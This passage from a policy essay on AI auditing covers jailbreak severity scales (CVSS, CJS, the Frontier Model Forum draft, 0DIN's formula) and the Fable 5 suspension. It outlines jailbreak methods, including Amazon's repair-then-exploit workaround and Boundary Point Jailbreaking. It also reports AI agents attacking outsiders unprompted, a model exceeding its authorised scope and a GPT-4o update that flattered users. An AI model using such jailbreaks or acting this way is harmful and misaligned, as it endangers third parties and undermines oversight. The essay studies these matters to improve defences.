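| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 163,000 |

The last row matters for systems that change often. If each update raises the failure rate by a tenth, ten updates take it from 1% to about 2.6%. An auditor who compares each version only with the previous one would almost certainly miss every increase. She should therefore compare each new version with the one she certified.

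Sending 2,300 requests to a chatbot is cheap, but running an agent 2,300 times may not be. A typical successful run in AISI's simulated company network costs $168, so 2,300 runs at that price would cost about $386,000. Auditors will often have to test agents with fewer runs and settle for detecting only large changes.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If an auditor retests an unchanged system every month and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, she has a 46% chance of raising at least one during the year, assuming the comparisons are independent. An automated monitor that applied the same rule every day would raise about 18 a year. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence before an alert counts, which means either running more trials or missing more real changes. The auditor should choose the rule before she sees the results, because otherwise she and the company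 can argue about every alert.

### Secret questions and new ones

To compare two rounds, the auditor needs to use some of the same requests in both. If she replaced them all, she could not tell whether the system had got worse or the requests had got harder. Repeating requests can also reduce the number she needs, since she can look only at those whose outcome has changed. In the best case, every request that failed before fails again and another 1% fail for the first time. About 800 repeated requests would then be enough to detect the rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%. In practice she would need more, because a language model's answers vary randomly.

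Questions that are reused must stay secret, which gets harder with every round because the auditor usually has to send them to the company's servers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions and the system's answers without the auditor's consent. They also suggest adding canary data, which is distinctive text that should appear nowhere else. If a later model can reproduce this text, it has probably learned from the test. The method doesn't catch a company that removes the canaries before training.

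A secret set that never changes also becomes less useful because it contains only old attacks. The auditor therefore needs to add new questions in each round, based on recently published jailbreaks and incidents, and should report those results separately. A higher failure rate on the repeated questions suggests that the system has become worse, while a high rate on the new ones may only mean that attackers have become better. If the company still has the old version, the auditor can try the new attacks on both versions to see which explanation is right.

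The monthly updates in China's standard for chatbots keep the test questions current, but the provider writes the questions itself, so the people who train the model can see all of them.

### Frequent or rare audits

Frequent audits cost more, although money is probably not the main obstacle for the largest developers. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, a company that paid for an audit at the lowest assurance level every 110 days would spend roughly $1–2 million a year. This is little for a company that trains leading models, but far too much for a small business such as a shop.

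Skilled auditors are harder to find than funding. An auditor of a leading AI company needs to understand AI evaluation, security and governance, and sometimes biology or weapons. If a government required frequent audits before there were enough such people, auditors would probably rush the work. Brundage and colleagues warn that impossible demands encourage auditors to cut corners, and they recommend tracking auditing capacity as demand grows.

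Audits also take time from the company's own experts. Gomez and colleagues note that formal internal audits often last several weeks and companies rarely repeat them every quarter or half-year, even in high-risk industries. The engineers who answer the auditor's questions are often the ones who would otherwise be fixing weaknesses. Too many reviews lead to "assurance fatigue", a term Gomez and colleagues take from earlier work on auditing AI companies. They would reserve quarterly or half-yearly audits for the riskiest areas and for the period after a serious incident.

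A company that faces the same checklist every few months learns to satisfy it, whether or not its systems become safer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. Standards also tend to take years to revise, so an auditor may spend each visit confirming that the company has solved an old problem. Auditing less often does not solve this, because a yearly checklist can be just as uninformative. Letting auditors change their methods and follow up on what they find helps more.

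The argument against rare audits is that a weakness that appears the day after a yearly audit may go unnoticed for a year, while customers continue to rely on the certificate. The delay is most serious for tests of the model itself, whose results Gomez and colleagues expect to go out of date much faster than findings about governance.

The case for frequent repetition is strongest for tests that a computer can easily rerun and weakest for interviews about who reports to whom. A yearly audit, such as the one in Illinois law, is a reasonable minimum for governance, but a company might release three models between audits. If auditors are scarce, their time is better spent on those releases and on incidents than on a second round of interviews.

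Auditors can also save effort by repeating only the tests that a change affects. The EU's general guide to product rules allows this even after a substantial modification, and a supplement to an existing certificate serves a similar purpose. But someone has to decide which tests the change affects. In CERRE's hospital example, the vendor of the risk score would reasonably have retested its own system and found an improvement, with no reason to test the alarm on the ward.

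## How the severity of a weakness is rated

The shoe shop's auditor could calculate that the manager story cost the shop an average of £24 per attempt. The harm from most jailbreaks can't be measured in money this way. If a chatbot explains how to break into a hospital's computers, the harm depends on who asked, what that person could already do, and whether anyone acts on the answer. A company that receives several such reports in a week still has to decide which weakness to fix first, and a government may have to decide whether to act on any of them.

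### The scoring system for software flaws

Software security has a common scale for severity, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. The basic score depends on how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and whether doing so lets them read the affected computer's data, change it or stop the computer from working. Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging program widely used on servers, scored the maximum of 10. An attacker needed no password and could take over a server by getting it to log a short piece of text.

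The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) fits jailbreaks badly, partly because it measures damage to computers. A chatbot that gives someone a recipe for a nerve agent puts people in danger, even though no data has been stolen and no server has crashed.

A jailbreak also has no single faulty component to replace, and a fix for one wording may miss others. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the American standards institute, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. The proof does not show how hard the remaining prompts are to find, which a severity rating has to estimate.

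Another difficulty is that an attack may work only some of the time. CVSS grades the complexity of an attack only as low or high, which is too coarse for a prompt that works in 12% of attempts on one model and 0.1% on another. The harm also depends on the model's abilities. The same prompt might get schoolbook chemistry from a weak model and expert help from a strong one, so an old jailbreak can become more dangerous when the developer releases a better model.

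Even for software, security experts have stopped relying on CVSS alone. The basic score ignores whether criminals are using a flaw and whether they can reach the vulnerable machine. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has replaced its CVSS-based rules for repairs with a decision method that considers such factors.

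### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

A simple alternative is to grade jailbreaks by what they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses three grades, based on how the company sets its classifiers. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits. They also block many requests that are probably harmless, as a buffer that Anthropic calls the safety margin.

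A minor jailbreak gets into the safety margin, or occasionally slightly past it, without reaching the core harmful behaviours. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic usually rates this kind as low to moderate in severity, because the attacker can do little else with it. A universal jailbreak is the most serious grade.

People define "universal" differently, however. A prompt that works on 80% of hacking requests and on nothing else would be universal under FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold. It would probably not qualify under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which requires a universal jailbreak to work reliably whatever the request. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) doesn't use a single threshold and instead distinguishes between jailbreaks that work for one prompt, for many in one field, and for many across several fields.

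Breadth alone is also a poor guide to harm. A narrow jailbreak that reveals one unknown flaw in software used by banks could do more damage than a universal jailbreak of a weak model.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework

In July 2026, after a disputed jailbreak led to the temporary suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic published a more detailed draft scale, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework. Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's most capable hacking model for defensive work. The scale covers only hacking. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

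| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
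| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

A jailbreak can score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization, or the reverse, because the first concerns skill at hacking and the second concerns skill at handling chatbots. Capability gain is lower when a model produces a mixture of good and useless attacks that only an expert can tell apart, because the attacker still needs that expertise.

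The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines which of five levels the jailbreak gets: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the points on each criterion work the same way, adding them is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent, much as the shop's auditor multiplied the chance of success by the size of the refund. For example, if each point stood for a threefold increase, a jailbreak with two more points for capability gain and one more for discoverability than another would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as serious.

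If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, a famous, easy prompt that produces only textbook material would be rated too highly, because it would score points on the other three criteria. Mitchell gives two of Anthropic's examples. A benign use of SQL injection, a standard database attack that many tutorials explain, is CJS-0. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is CJS-4.

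The assessor may raise the calculated level but never lower it. The assessor can raise it when a single output is dangerous by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. The calculation alone would give a jailbreak that exposed only one vulnerability no points for breadth, however serious the vulnerability was. The assessor can also raise the level if no quick fix exists, or if combining the jailbreak with another open weakness makes it much worse.

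Anthropic wants severity to determine its response, but *Redeploying Fable 5* makes a specific promise only for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks. For these, Anthropic will start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Because there is no specific promise for less severe jailbreaks, a company and a government could agree that a jailbreak is CJS-3 and still disagree about what to do.

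### Log4Shell before and after

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with an imaginary jailbreak that gets a model to find the Log4Shell flaw. It assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw when it became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe at that time because it would have given an attacker something new and extremely valuable. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output from the same model is rated CJS-0.

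Log4Shell itself still has a CVSS score of 10, because the flaw is as dangerous as ever to an unpatched server. CVSS rates the flaw, whereas CJS rates what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities.

Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. Some organisations take months to install a repair, and until then an attacker benefits from a program that exploits the flaw. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers sometimes build such programs from public reports or from the repair itself, so it blocks Fable 5 from writing exploits automatically. A jailbreak that produced a reliable exploit for a known flaw could therefore still score above zero, provided existing tools couldn't do the same.

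### The Frontier Model Forum's version

By late 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had released the industry's second draft, version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, says it is meant to be a common way to measure attempts to bypass AI models' cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it.

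The Forum scores four similar criteria from 0 to 3 and groups them in pairs. Capability gain and scope make up severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. Some scores are defined fairly concretely. For a 3 on scope, the jailbreak must work in at least two unrelated kinds of hacking, such as finding flaws and writing malware, without anyone redesigning it. For a 3 on ease of deployment, a novice must be able to get an automated attack with little effort.

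As in Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond existing tools. For example, a jailbreak that only helps an attacker flood a website with traffic would score 0, because attackers can already buy that service on the black market. The Forum stresses that a company should still deal with such a jailbreak under its ordinary policies.

The Forum invited comments on the framework until 21 December and advised against relying on it in the meantime. Several of the largest developers are members, which could make adoption easier, but members don't have to use the severity scale.

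### 0DIN's formula

0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, takes a more mechanical approach. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each jailbreak a score from 0 to 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25 BV + 0.15 BM + 0.30 RT + 0.30 FD)

Each term runs from 0 to 1:

- **BV** is the share of the tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects.
- **BM** is the share of the tested models that it affects.
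- **RT**, or retargetability, is the share of the tested subjects on which it works. It is zero if nobody can adapt the jailbreak to another subject.
- **FD**, or fidelity, is the average quality of the output on a scale of 0 to 100, divided by 100.

0DIN caps the vendor term at six vendors and the model term at 15 models. In its example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and has an average fidelity of 80%:

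10 × (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.667 + 0.30 × 0.8)

= 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.20 + 0.24) = 6.95

Fidelity is measured with standard tests. In a test about illegal drugs, a program checks the answer for the necessary ingredients and a valid temperature. In the copyright test, it measures how much of the first chapter of the first Harry Potter book the model has reproduced. In *JEF Framework Expansion*, Thal (2026) counts seven such scoring attributes, including chemical and biological threats and genetic manipulation.

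Anyone with the same outputs can repeat this calculation. That is an advantage over CJS, where two assessors may reasonably disagree about how much an expert hacker would gain. But the formula has no term for how much harm an output could cause. A model that reproduces the Harry Potter chapter perfectly gets the same fidelity score as one that gives complete instructions for a nerve agent.

### Opposite rankings

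Severity scales can rate the same jailbreak very differently, as two hypothetical examples show. Jailbreak A works on every model and every subject, but the hacking advice it produces is in any beginner's tutorial. Jailbreak B works on one model and only for hacking, but it lets users find unknown flaws in widely used software.

| | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors affected | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
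| Models affected | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Retargetability | 1 | 0 |
| Fidelity | 90% | 100% |
| 0DIN score | 9.7 | 3.65 |
| CJS capability gain | Zero, so CJS-0 | Highest score |

0DIN's formula puts A far ahead because 40% of the score depends on reach across vendors and models, and another 30% on reach across subjects. CJS puts B ahead because A gives attackers nothing new. 0DIN's score is useful to a company that wants to know which trick defeats the most chatbots, but a government worried about attacks on hospitals should care more about B.

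A jailbreak could even get a lower CJS level because it works on many models. Suppose one prompt unlocks five equally capable models. Each developer could argue that its own model adds nothing because the other four already offer attackers the same help. The sensible baseline is what attackers could do before anyone found the prompt. But a developer that scores the jailbreak a month after the others may be tempted to include their models' failures in that baseline.

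### Developers who score their own flaws

Anthropic's draft lets a developer score jailbreaks of its own models, and a low score may spare the developer an expensive repair or an argument with the government. Resilient Cyber predicts that a scale owned by developers will lack credibility, and would prefer an independent owner such as OWASP, which publishes security guidance. Its author is a founding member of OWASP's scoring project, so the recommendation isn't neutral, but the developers' conflict of interest is real. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also criticises Anthropic's ambitions, but agrees that the jailbreak behind the suspension was minor at most, while admitting that its knowledge is limited.

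Published criteria offer some protection because an outsider who has the prompt can score it and challenge the developer's result. The ban on lowering the total prevents the developer from reducing a score it finds inconvenient. But the developer still chooses the four numbers, and it can end the process by setting the capability gain to zero, so an outside check is most valuable for that number.

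CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants, test it on other developers' models and rate it on their own scale. CNAS's scale includes depth, which measures whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a long conversation or an agent's extended task. Government assessors would have no product to protect, but an agency that had already restricted a model might find it hard to conclude that the jailbreak was trivial.

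Nobody can rate a jailbreak if its finder never reports it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* argues that developers need to give outside researchers effective ways to report jailbreaks. Anthropic has opened a reporting channel for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers who report through a bounty programme may overrate severity, the opposite of developers' bias, because a more serious finding can earn them more money.

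### A baseline that moves

Capability gain depends on what else is available, so a jailbreak's score can fall while the danger stays the same. Suppose a jailbroken model can write ransomware that no other tool can match, which makes the capability gain high. A year later, a competitor releases a model that will write equally good ransomware for anyone who asks. The gain from the original jailbreak drops to zero, although the ransomware is just as destructive and more people can get it. Severity scores could fall across the whole industry in this way even as it became more dangerous.

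The least careful developers may have the most influence on the baseline for rating severity. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI's search found 448 distinct universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If assessors treat what attackers can get from these two models as already available, they will rate a jailbreak of a better-defended model only on what it gives attackers beyond that.

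A developer's own earlier models can also raise the baseline. Anthropic tested whether eight other models could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in the report that led to Fable 5's suspension. All eight could, and five of them were Anthropic's. Its conclusion did not depend on those five, because two OpenAI models and Kimi K2.7 also succeeded. But in future, a company could release a capable model and then cite it as evidence that a jailbreak of its next model gives attackers no new capability.

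Anthropic has good reason to measure gain this way. Blocking one model does little to stop an attacker who can use another, and it prevents defenders from using the model to find and repair flaws. Engineers who spend a week on a jailbreak that gives attackers no added ability also have less time for one that does.

That argument is strong for deciding which jailbreak a company should fix first, but weak for judging how much danger the public faces. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest leading models that attackers can reach. If several models offer the same dangerous help, the right response may be to fix all of them. Assessors could show this by publishing two ratings, one for the harm itself and one for how much the weakness adds to what attackers can already do with a dated list of existing tools.

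FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards uses a different kind of baseline, a set of attacks that a leading model should withstand. These attacks use publicly documented techniques that other developers already defend against, so the more careful developers raise the standard for the rest. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described the "baselining challenge" as an open question, and the Forum's jailbreak framework still measures gain against a moving baseline.

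### Guessing who else knows

To score discoverability, an assessor has to estimate how easily other people could find a jailbreak. She knows how long her own team took to find it, but not whether a criminal has already found it too. If she scores its discoverability as 0 because a trusted researcher is keeping it secret, she is assuming that nobody else has it.

Better search methods can also make an old estimate wrong. In February 2026, AISI published a technique called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. As CNAS explains, the attacker adds random distortions to a batch of harmful prompts until some get through, uses the proportion that get through to improve the attack, and gradually removes the distortions. Two months later, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. A jailbreak that scored 0 because it took months of specialist work may deserve a much higher score once such tools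 are available.

In software security, data has replaced some of this guesswork. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days, using more than 1,400 features and records of attacks from several security companies. An equivalent for jailbreaks would need similar records, many of which are in AI developers' private logs. For now, the cost of finding a jailbreak is a useful substitute. If a $58 automated search can find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, an assessor has little reason to assume that attackers will not.

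Severity also depends on how many jailbreaks a model has. If a model has 448 known universal jailbreaks, keeping one secret protects almost nobody, because an attacker needs only one of the others. An assessor who scores each jailbreak separately could give many of them a low discoverability score and miss how easy the model is to break.

### Harm that nobody prompted

CJS and the 0DIN formula both assume that an attacker has tricked a model into misbehaving. In AISI's tests of July 2026, agents attacked outsiders even though nobody had tricked them. The incident has no natural score on either scale, because an assessor can't rate how easy a jailbreak was to discover when there was no jailbreak.

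Neither scale fully accounts for what a system can do where a customer has installed it. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer service chatbot with a model that can operate a company's critical computers. The same jailbreak would be far more serious for the second. In the shoe shop, the £25 limit on refunds would cut the average cost of the manager story from £24 per attempt to £3, even if the story worked just as often. Access matters at least as much when an agent acts without being prompted, because it determines how much damage the agent can do.

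OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System is a broader proposal. It covers model manipulation, training data poisoning and agents that behave in ways people did not intend, and it focuses first on the security risks of agents. Its founding members include people from NIST, the National Security Agency, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. It was also unfinished, having reached version 0.8 by mid-2026.

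A rating for unprompted behaviour could start with facts that testers already record, such as how often the agent misbehaved, what it had access to, whether it hid its actions and whether anyone could undo them. Frequency alone would be misleading, because an agent that plants malicious code in popular software once in 1,000 runs could harm thousands of people who have never used the agent, whereas one that deletes a temporary file in 30% of its runs is a nuisance.

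## When a weakness justifies withdrawing a system from general use

Once developers know how severe a weakness is, they still have to choose a response, and most responses leave the system running. The shoe shop retrained its classifier and put a clerk in charge of larger refunds, so it never had to withdraw the system and send customers back to the email form.

### Responses short of withdrawal

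The lightest response is a patch, in which engineers train the model or a classifier on the reported technique and its variations. Most users notice little. A patch works best against a narrow jailbreak whose variations are easy to predict.

If the variations are hard to predict, the developer can tighten the classifier to block a wider range of requests. Anthropic sorts hacking requests to Fable 5 into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of water supplies, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, which both authorized professionals and criminals do. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other models can already find, and benign use includes debugging. The classifiers are meant to stop everything in the first two groups and, as a safety margin, a large fraction of the third. Tightening them mostly means blocking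 more of the third group, including requests from legitimate users. The change is easy to reverse. Anthropic later adjusted the biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests than at launch, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

The developer can pass a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Users still get an answer, but any attackers among them get it from a model that is less skilled at hacking. This fallback gives no protection if the weaker model can give the same dangerous answer.

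Removing a tool from an agent is often more reliable than filtering. If the shop disconnects its assistant from the refund system, no customer can trick it into issuing a refund with a story about a courier, but honest customers will also have to wait for a clerk. A developer can also cut off an agent's internet access or stop it from running programs.

The developer can also limit a system, or its most dangerous functions, to vetted users. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. Vetting shuts out many people who would use the system well, and it can fail. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that US officials suspected that a South Korean telecommunications company on the Mythos list had ties to China.

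### Suspension, permanent withdrawal and downloaded copies

A suspension stops general access until the developer has fixed the weakness or shown that it does little harm. It makes sense when the harm could be large and no lighter response would work soon enough. Permanent withdrawal makes sense when the developer cannot fix the weakness without ruining the system. In March 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay off Twitter within a day of launching it, after users had taught it to post racist messages. Tay reappeared briefly by mistake the following week, and Microsoft then retired it.

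Both responses depend on the developer running the system on computers it controls. Once a developer has published a model's weights, closing the download page does not remove the copies people already have. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters and train it further until it stops refusing requests. A safer version helps only the people who choose to install it, which an attacker has no reason to do.

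In early 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a public forum. Meta sent takedown requests but could not recover the copies people had already downloaded.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that downloadable models have so far escaped American export restrictions because nobody can practically contain them after publication. A government can therefore shut down a model with private weights overnight while a published model of similar ability stays in circulation. The developer of a downloadable model has to decide before release whether to withhold it, allowing for weaknesses that nobody has found yet. A cautious developer could offer the model through its own servers for some months before publishing the weights.

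### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested its safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read their paper, describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic says that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two accounts may describe the same thing, because a script that tests a repair often has to attempt the attack.

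Amazon told Anthropic about the technique. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models, including other companies'.

The two sides give different accounts of the next day. An Anthropic source told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's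 letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

American export law treats the transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered foreign customers in the country and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut down both models for everyone. Lutnick apparently intended this. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a call that evening that the order meant the company couldn't have the model out.

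Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington and tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. It found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, spotted the same flaws and could reproduce the exploit. On 26 June the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the shutdown.

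By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

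Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* says that the classifier blocks requests without changing what the model can do. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. If those tests were right, the fix barely limited attackers who used Amazon's technique, while programmers with harmless requests lost the stronger model. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, some users complained within days about restrictions on coding and basic biology questions.

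### The government's reasons

Lutnick gave no reason in his letter. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on social media that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Another accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). A source close to the company told Fox Business that it had never refused to fix anything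 and that its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

The two sides also disagree about the jailbreak. Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If they did, the case for a suspension was strong. Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that every potential jailbreak it had been told about was harmless or minor, and Moussouris's description of Amazon's paper supports this. Officials described the danger to reporters without giving evidence that outsiders could check.

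The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in the talks about Fable 5, and thezvi cites a later report in The Verge that traced the suspicion to a brief incident some weeks before. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that Anthropic had added about 50 users to an approved list of 111 for Mythos, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Such worries would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to vetted users.

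### Whether the government overreacted

SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that an open letter from security experts, with 126 signatures, asked the government to lift its order blocking access to Fable. They argued that the technique at issue only enabled code review that other models could also do. They also wanted future enforcement to be transparent, with "appropriate time given to remediate", according to Defense One (2026).

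Moussouris argues that programmers need a model that can repair code and test the repairs, so Anthropic could not remove this ability without harming defenders. She serves on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department. Anthropic chose her to read the paper, but she told The Atlantic that it wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Davi Ottenheimer, a security expert who opposed the order, accused some of the letter's signatories of playing down hacking abilities they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said the letter's statements contradicted each other. The claims that Fable 5 offers attackers nothing special and that defenders badly need it are in some tension. They could both be true if the model is unusually good at repairing software while the jailbreak unlocks only commonplace results, but each needs its own evidence.

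The blogger Thezvi thinks a government must be able to take a model offline in an emergency, and that Anthropic should have complied first and argued afterwards. But Thezvi also considers this order a mistake, because the technique gave attackers no added ability. The best reply is that a broken safeguard is dangerous even if the first person to get past it did nothing harmful. To test whether the technique is dangerous, Thezvi proposes an experiment using real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos could exploit and weaker models could not. Some testers would attack it using Fable 5 and the technique, and others using the weaker models. If the first group did better, the technique would be dangerous.

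Anthropic's comparison used the flaws in Amazon's report, which were easy enough for weaker models to find, so it could not show whether the same technique would also get the model to find harder ones.

Lawyers raised a separate objection. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that Lutnick had relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka calls the order a significant expansion of export control. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in comments quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* notes that both sides accept that a government may restrict dangerous AI exports. They disagree about how serious a flaw must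 be to justify a restriction and what process should decide.

On the published evidence, the government overreacted. Suspending the system for a few days while somebody ran an experiment like thezvi's would have been defensible. Nearly three weeks without a public finding of added harm is much harder to justify. The government may have had secret evidence, but then the settlement is puzzling, because a classifier aimed at one technique would do little about a general failure of the safeguards and nothing about Chinese access to Mythos.

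### Three decisions at OpenAI

In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, although no jailbreak or government order had prompted it to. The update flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and changed the model's written instructions on 27 April to reduce the problem. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

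The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later promised to treat such behaviour as a possible reason to block a launch. Restoring the old version was an easy decision because users lost only the improvements in the update. The flattery affected ordinary conversations, whereas a jailbreak harms people only when someone uses it.

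In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. No customer depended on the model yet, so shelving it harmed the public less than switching off a service already in use would have. A developer can reasonably cancel a release on weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw a system.

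OpenAI made the opposite decision about GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it announced that the model had reached Critical, the top level of cyber capability on OpenAI's scale, and two days later it began releasing it. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. The release decision depends on what people can do with the model once these safeguards are on, which the Critical rating does not measure.

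This relies heavily on the safeguards, since GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked outsiders in AISI's simulation when its classifiers were off. Classifiers that detect harmful requests may be less useful against the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, since an agent can exceed its instructions even when its user asked for nothing harmful. That may partly explain why OpenAI treated the two models differently.

### Who may order a withdrawal

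The EU's AI Act gives national authorities and the European Commission the power to have AI systems withdrawn. The Act uses "withdrawal" for stopping further supply and "recall" for measures that include disabling a system already in use. Under Article 79, a national authority that has good reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority tells the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't act, the authority can restrict or ban the system. Article 82 covers systems that comply but are still dangerous.

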